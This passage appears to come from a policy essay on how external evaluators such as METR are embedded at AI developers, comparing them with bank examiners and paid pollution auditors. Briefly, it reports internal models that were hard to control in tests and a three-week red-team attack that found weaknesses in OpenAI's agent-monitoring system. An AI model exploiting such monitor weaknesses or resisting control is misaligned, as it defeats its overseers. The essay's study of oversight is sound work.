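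Measurement could not have settled the matter either, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of two. Anthropic would have met the threshold if the policy required only the upper end of the interval to exceed two, but not if it required the whole interval to do so. The choice of baseline also matters, since a past rate 10% higher would reduce the figure of 1.9 to 1.7. Anthropic could have left less to its own judgement by fixing the baseline and the rule for handling uncertainty in advance, and letting METR do the calculation. Disputes about the index would still have remained.

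It is hard for outsiders to prove that a company did not expect what it says it expected, but putting the statement in a prospectus gives it some legal weight. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in such a document is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, but can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about the basis for that opinion. A blog post about the same threshold would have carried less legal risk.

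Anthropic did not have to stop training after the declaration, because in February it had dropped its promise to pause. The declaration fits the argument that a company reports danger more candidly when doing so won't force it to halt. The August report does not fit, because Anthropic faced no automatic pause then either, yet the public version was more reassuring than the private one.

### The comparison with bank examiners

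Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, and resident examiners narrow that gap in knowledge. The company admitted that the comparison was imperfect, and the powers of examiners at American national banks show how much the two arrangements differ.

| Power | Examiner at a national bank | METR at Anthropic |
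|---|---|---|
| Seeing records | The law opens all the bank's affairs to examination | The agreement opens most internal material, with three exceptions |
| Questioning staff | Examiners can put officers under oath | Evaluators can hold conversations |
| Dealing with obstruction | Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime | METR can complain publicly |
| Ordering changes | The regulator can stop a practice, fine the bank or remove its officers | None |
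| Staying | The bank cannot send the examiners away | METR needs Anthropic's continued consent |
| Publishing findings | Examination reports are confidential | METR can publish, subject to redactions |

METR's only leverage is publication, because it needs someone else to read its report and respond. A bank examiner rarely needs publicity, because the regulator can order the bank to act.

Research suggests that bank supervision reduces risk. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks that ranked lower because their districts had bigger banks. The banks under closer supervision held safer loans and had steadier earnings, but did not grow more slowly. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied what happened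 after a regulator of savings banks moved a regional office from Arkansas to Texas in 1983 and lost many of the office's staff. Examinations became less frequent, and the savings banks in that region took more risks and failed more often.

The supervisors in both studies could force a bank to change, so neither study separates the effect of inspecting banks from the effect of ordering them to change. We therefore can't infer from the results what evaluators with METR's powers would achieve.

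Ratings can also depend on who does the examining. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. The study attributed the states' leniency partly to concern for the local economy and found no sign that examiners were hoping for jobs at banks.

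Examiners can also come to see things as the bank does, which economists call capture. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and a culture that discouraged dissent. METR's team faces a similar danger, since it shares an office with people who work on the same problems and whose goodwill it needs. Regulators rotate examiners between banks partly for this reason. METR could do the same, but few people have the expertise, and Anthropic wants to limit leaks, which is easier with a small group.

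Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." But METR has one evaluator for about every 900 Anthropic employees, a higher ratio than bank regulators have had. In 2012 the main regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, or one for every 4,000 employees. The examiners did not prevent traders in the bank's London office from losing more than $6 billion that year. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the office's results out of some of its regular reports to the regulator.

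Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about many of its problems before it collapsed in March 2023. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, and the Federal Reserve's own review blamed its supervisors for not forcing the bank to fix them sooner. So even examiners who know of a danger and have the power to act may act too late. METR has no such power, so it depends even more on others acting quickly.

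### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic requires embedded evaluators to own none of its shares and not to depend on it financially. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does accept access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers sell model use. The tokens have a cash value, but access matters more because METR could not do much of its work without it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if it receives no payment.

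Paying evaluators in shares would create a much stronger conflict of interest. Suppose Anthropic paid an evaluator $2 million in stock that the evaluator had to hold for several years. If an alarming report lowered the share price by 10%, publishing it would cost the evaluator $200,000. An evaluator paid a fixed cash fee would lose nothing. Stock might give an evaluator a stake in preventing a disaster, but as with managers' stock, that stake would not include harm to outsiders.

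Paying the evaluator in cash does not solve the problem if the developer decides whether to rehire the evaluator. If a harsh report reduced the chance of a second $2 million contract from 90% to 60%, the evaluator would lose $600,000 in expected income, three times the loss in the example with shares.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that changed the rules for a random group of factories. These factories were assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories then polluted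 less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show how much the source of the money mattered by itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. AI developers could instead pay into a similar fund, and a regulator could assign the evaluators. Rechecking the evaluators' work would be harder than rechecking a measurement of chimney smoke, because two competent teams can more easily disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

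Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, has had a more direct financial connection to the company. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but any assessor that might sell itself to a developer has a reason not to offend that developer.

Donations can also bias an evaluator, because donors who fear an AI catastrophe may give more if it reports alarming results. Some donors could also be shareholders, since Anthropic's founders have promised most of their stock to charity. An evaluator that accepts a gift from a shareholder should ask for cash rather than shares, preferably from a fund in which the donor has no further say.

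### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator needs employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, which reported both sides of the dispute, OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

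The researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that communicating with METR was part of his job and that the company had objected to how he did it. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. The researchers also wrote that they feared messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

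The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while helping an outside evaluator, particularly if the rule is vague about what the evaluator may know. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and an employee cannot decide alone which of them to share. But outsiders have not seen the messages, so they cannot tell whether the breach was serious or whether OpenAI would have punished it as severely in another context.

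Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. Apollo's terms add to this risk because an unapproved employee cannot raise a concern with Apollo in confidence, and Apollo cannot publish what any employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, report OpenAI's refusal to confirm a statement. California's Senate Bill 53 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR, which had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, among these recipients.

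Balesni recalled that during his last week at OpenAI, he watched outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer". All three researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from that promise.

### Fears about unreleased models

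On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. By its account, these models were far more capable than the public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe, a point the Hugging Face incident supports.

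The Axios report relied on anonymous sources, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. The report does not show how many employees share these fears or whether the test results justify them. Embedded evaluators could check whether the fears are justified, because they can see unreleased models and the records of how those models behave. But Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models at OpenAI. If its assessors found that the fears were justified, they could tell the company, but the public might learn of it only through another leak.

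### When the company disagrees

An evaluator's mildest option is to persuade the developer before publication. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, and in May published both its original review and an updated one. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report as the updated review anticipated. A developer is also likely to welcome findings that it can easily act on. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI could repair these without much delay to a product.

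If persuasion fails, METR can publish its disagreement, as it did over the August risk report. Five days later, Anthropic declared that its threshold had been met, but it had already warned that this might be imminent, so METR's report may have affected only the timing. An evaluator can also take its case to people with more power. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident in September. At Anthropic, the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects could ask METR's team what the company had left out of its reports and then vote to delay a model.

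Inspections work in Fallah and Jordan's model because the agent loses its pay after a bad result, but METR does not control any payments. Its reports would have a similar effect only if investors, customers or regulators responded to them. Two weeks after METR published its findings, Anthropic listed and investors still bought its shares.

An evaluator's last resort is to resign and explain why. The threat has some force because a resignation would embarrass a developer that has advertised its evaluators. But an evaluator can resign only once, and it would lose access to the company's models when it considered them most dangerous. A regulator could keep outside evaluation going by requiring the developer to give a replacement the same access.
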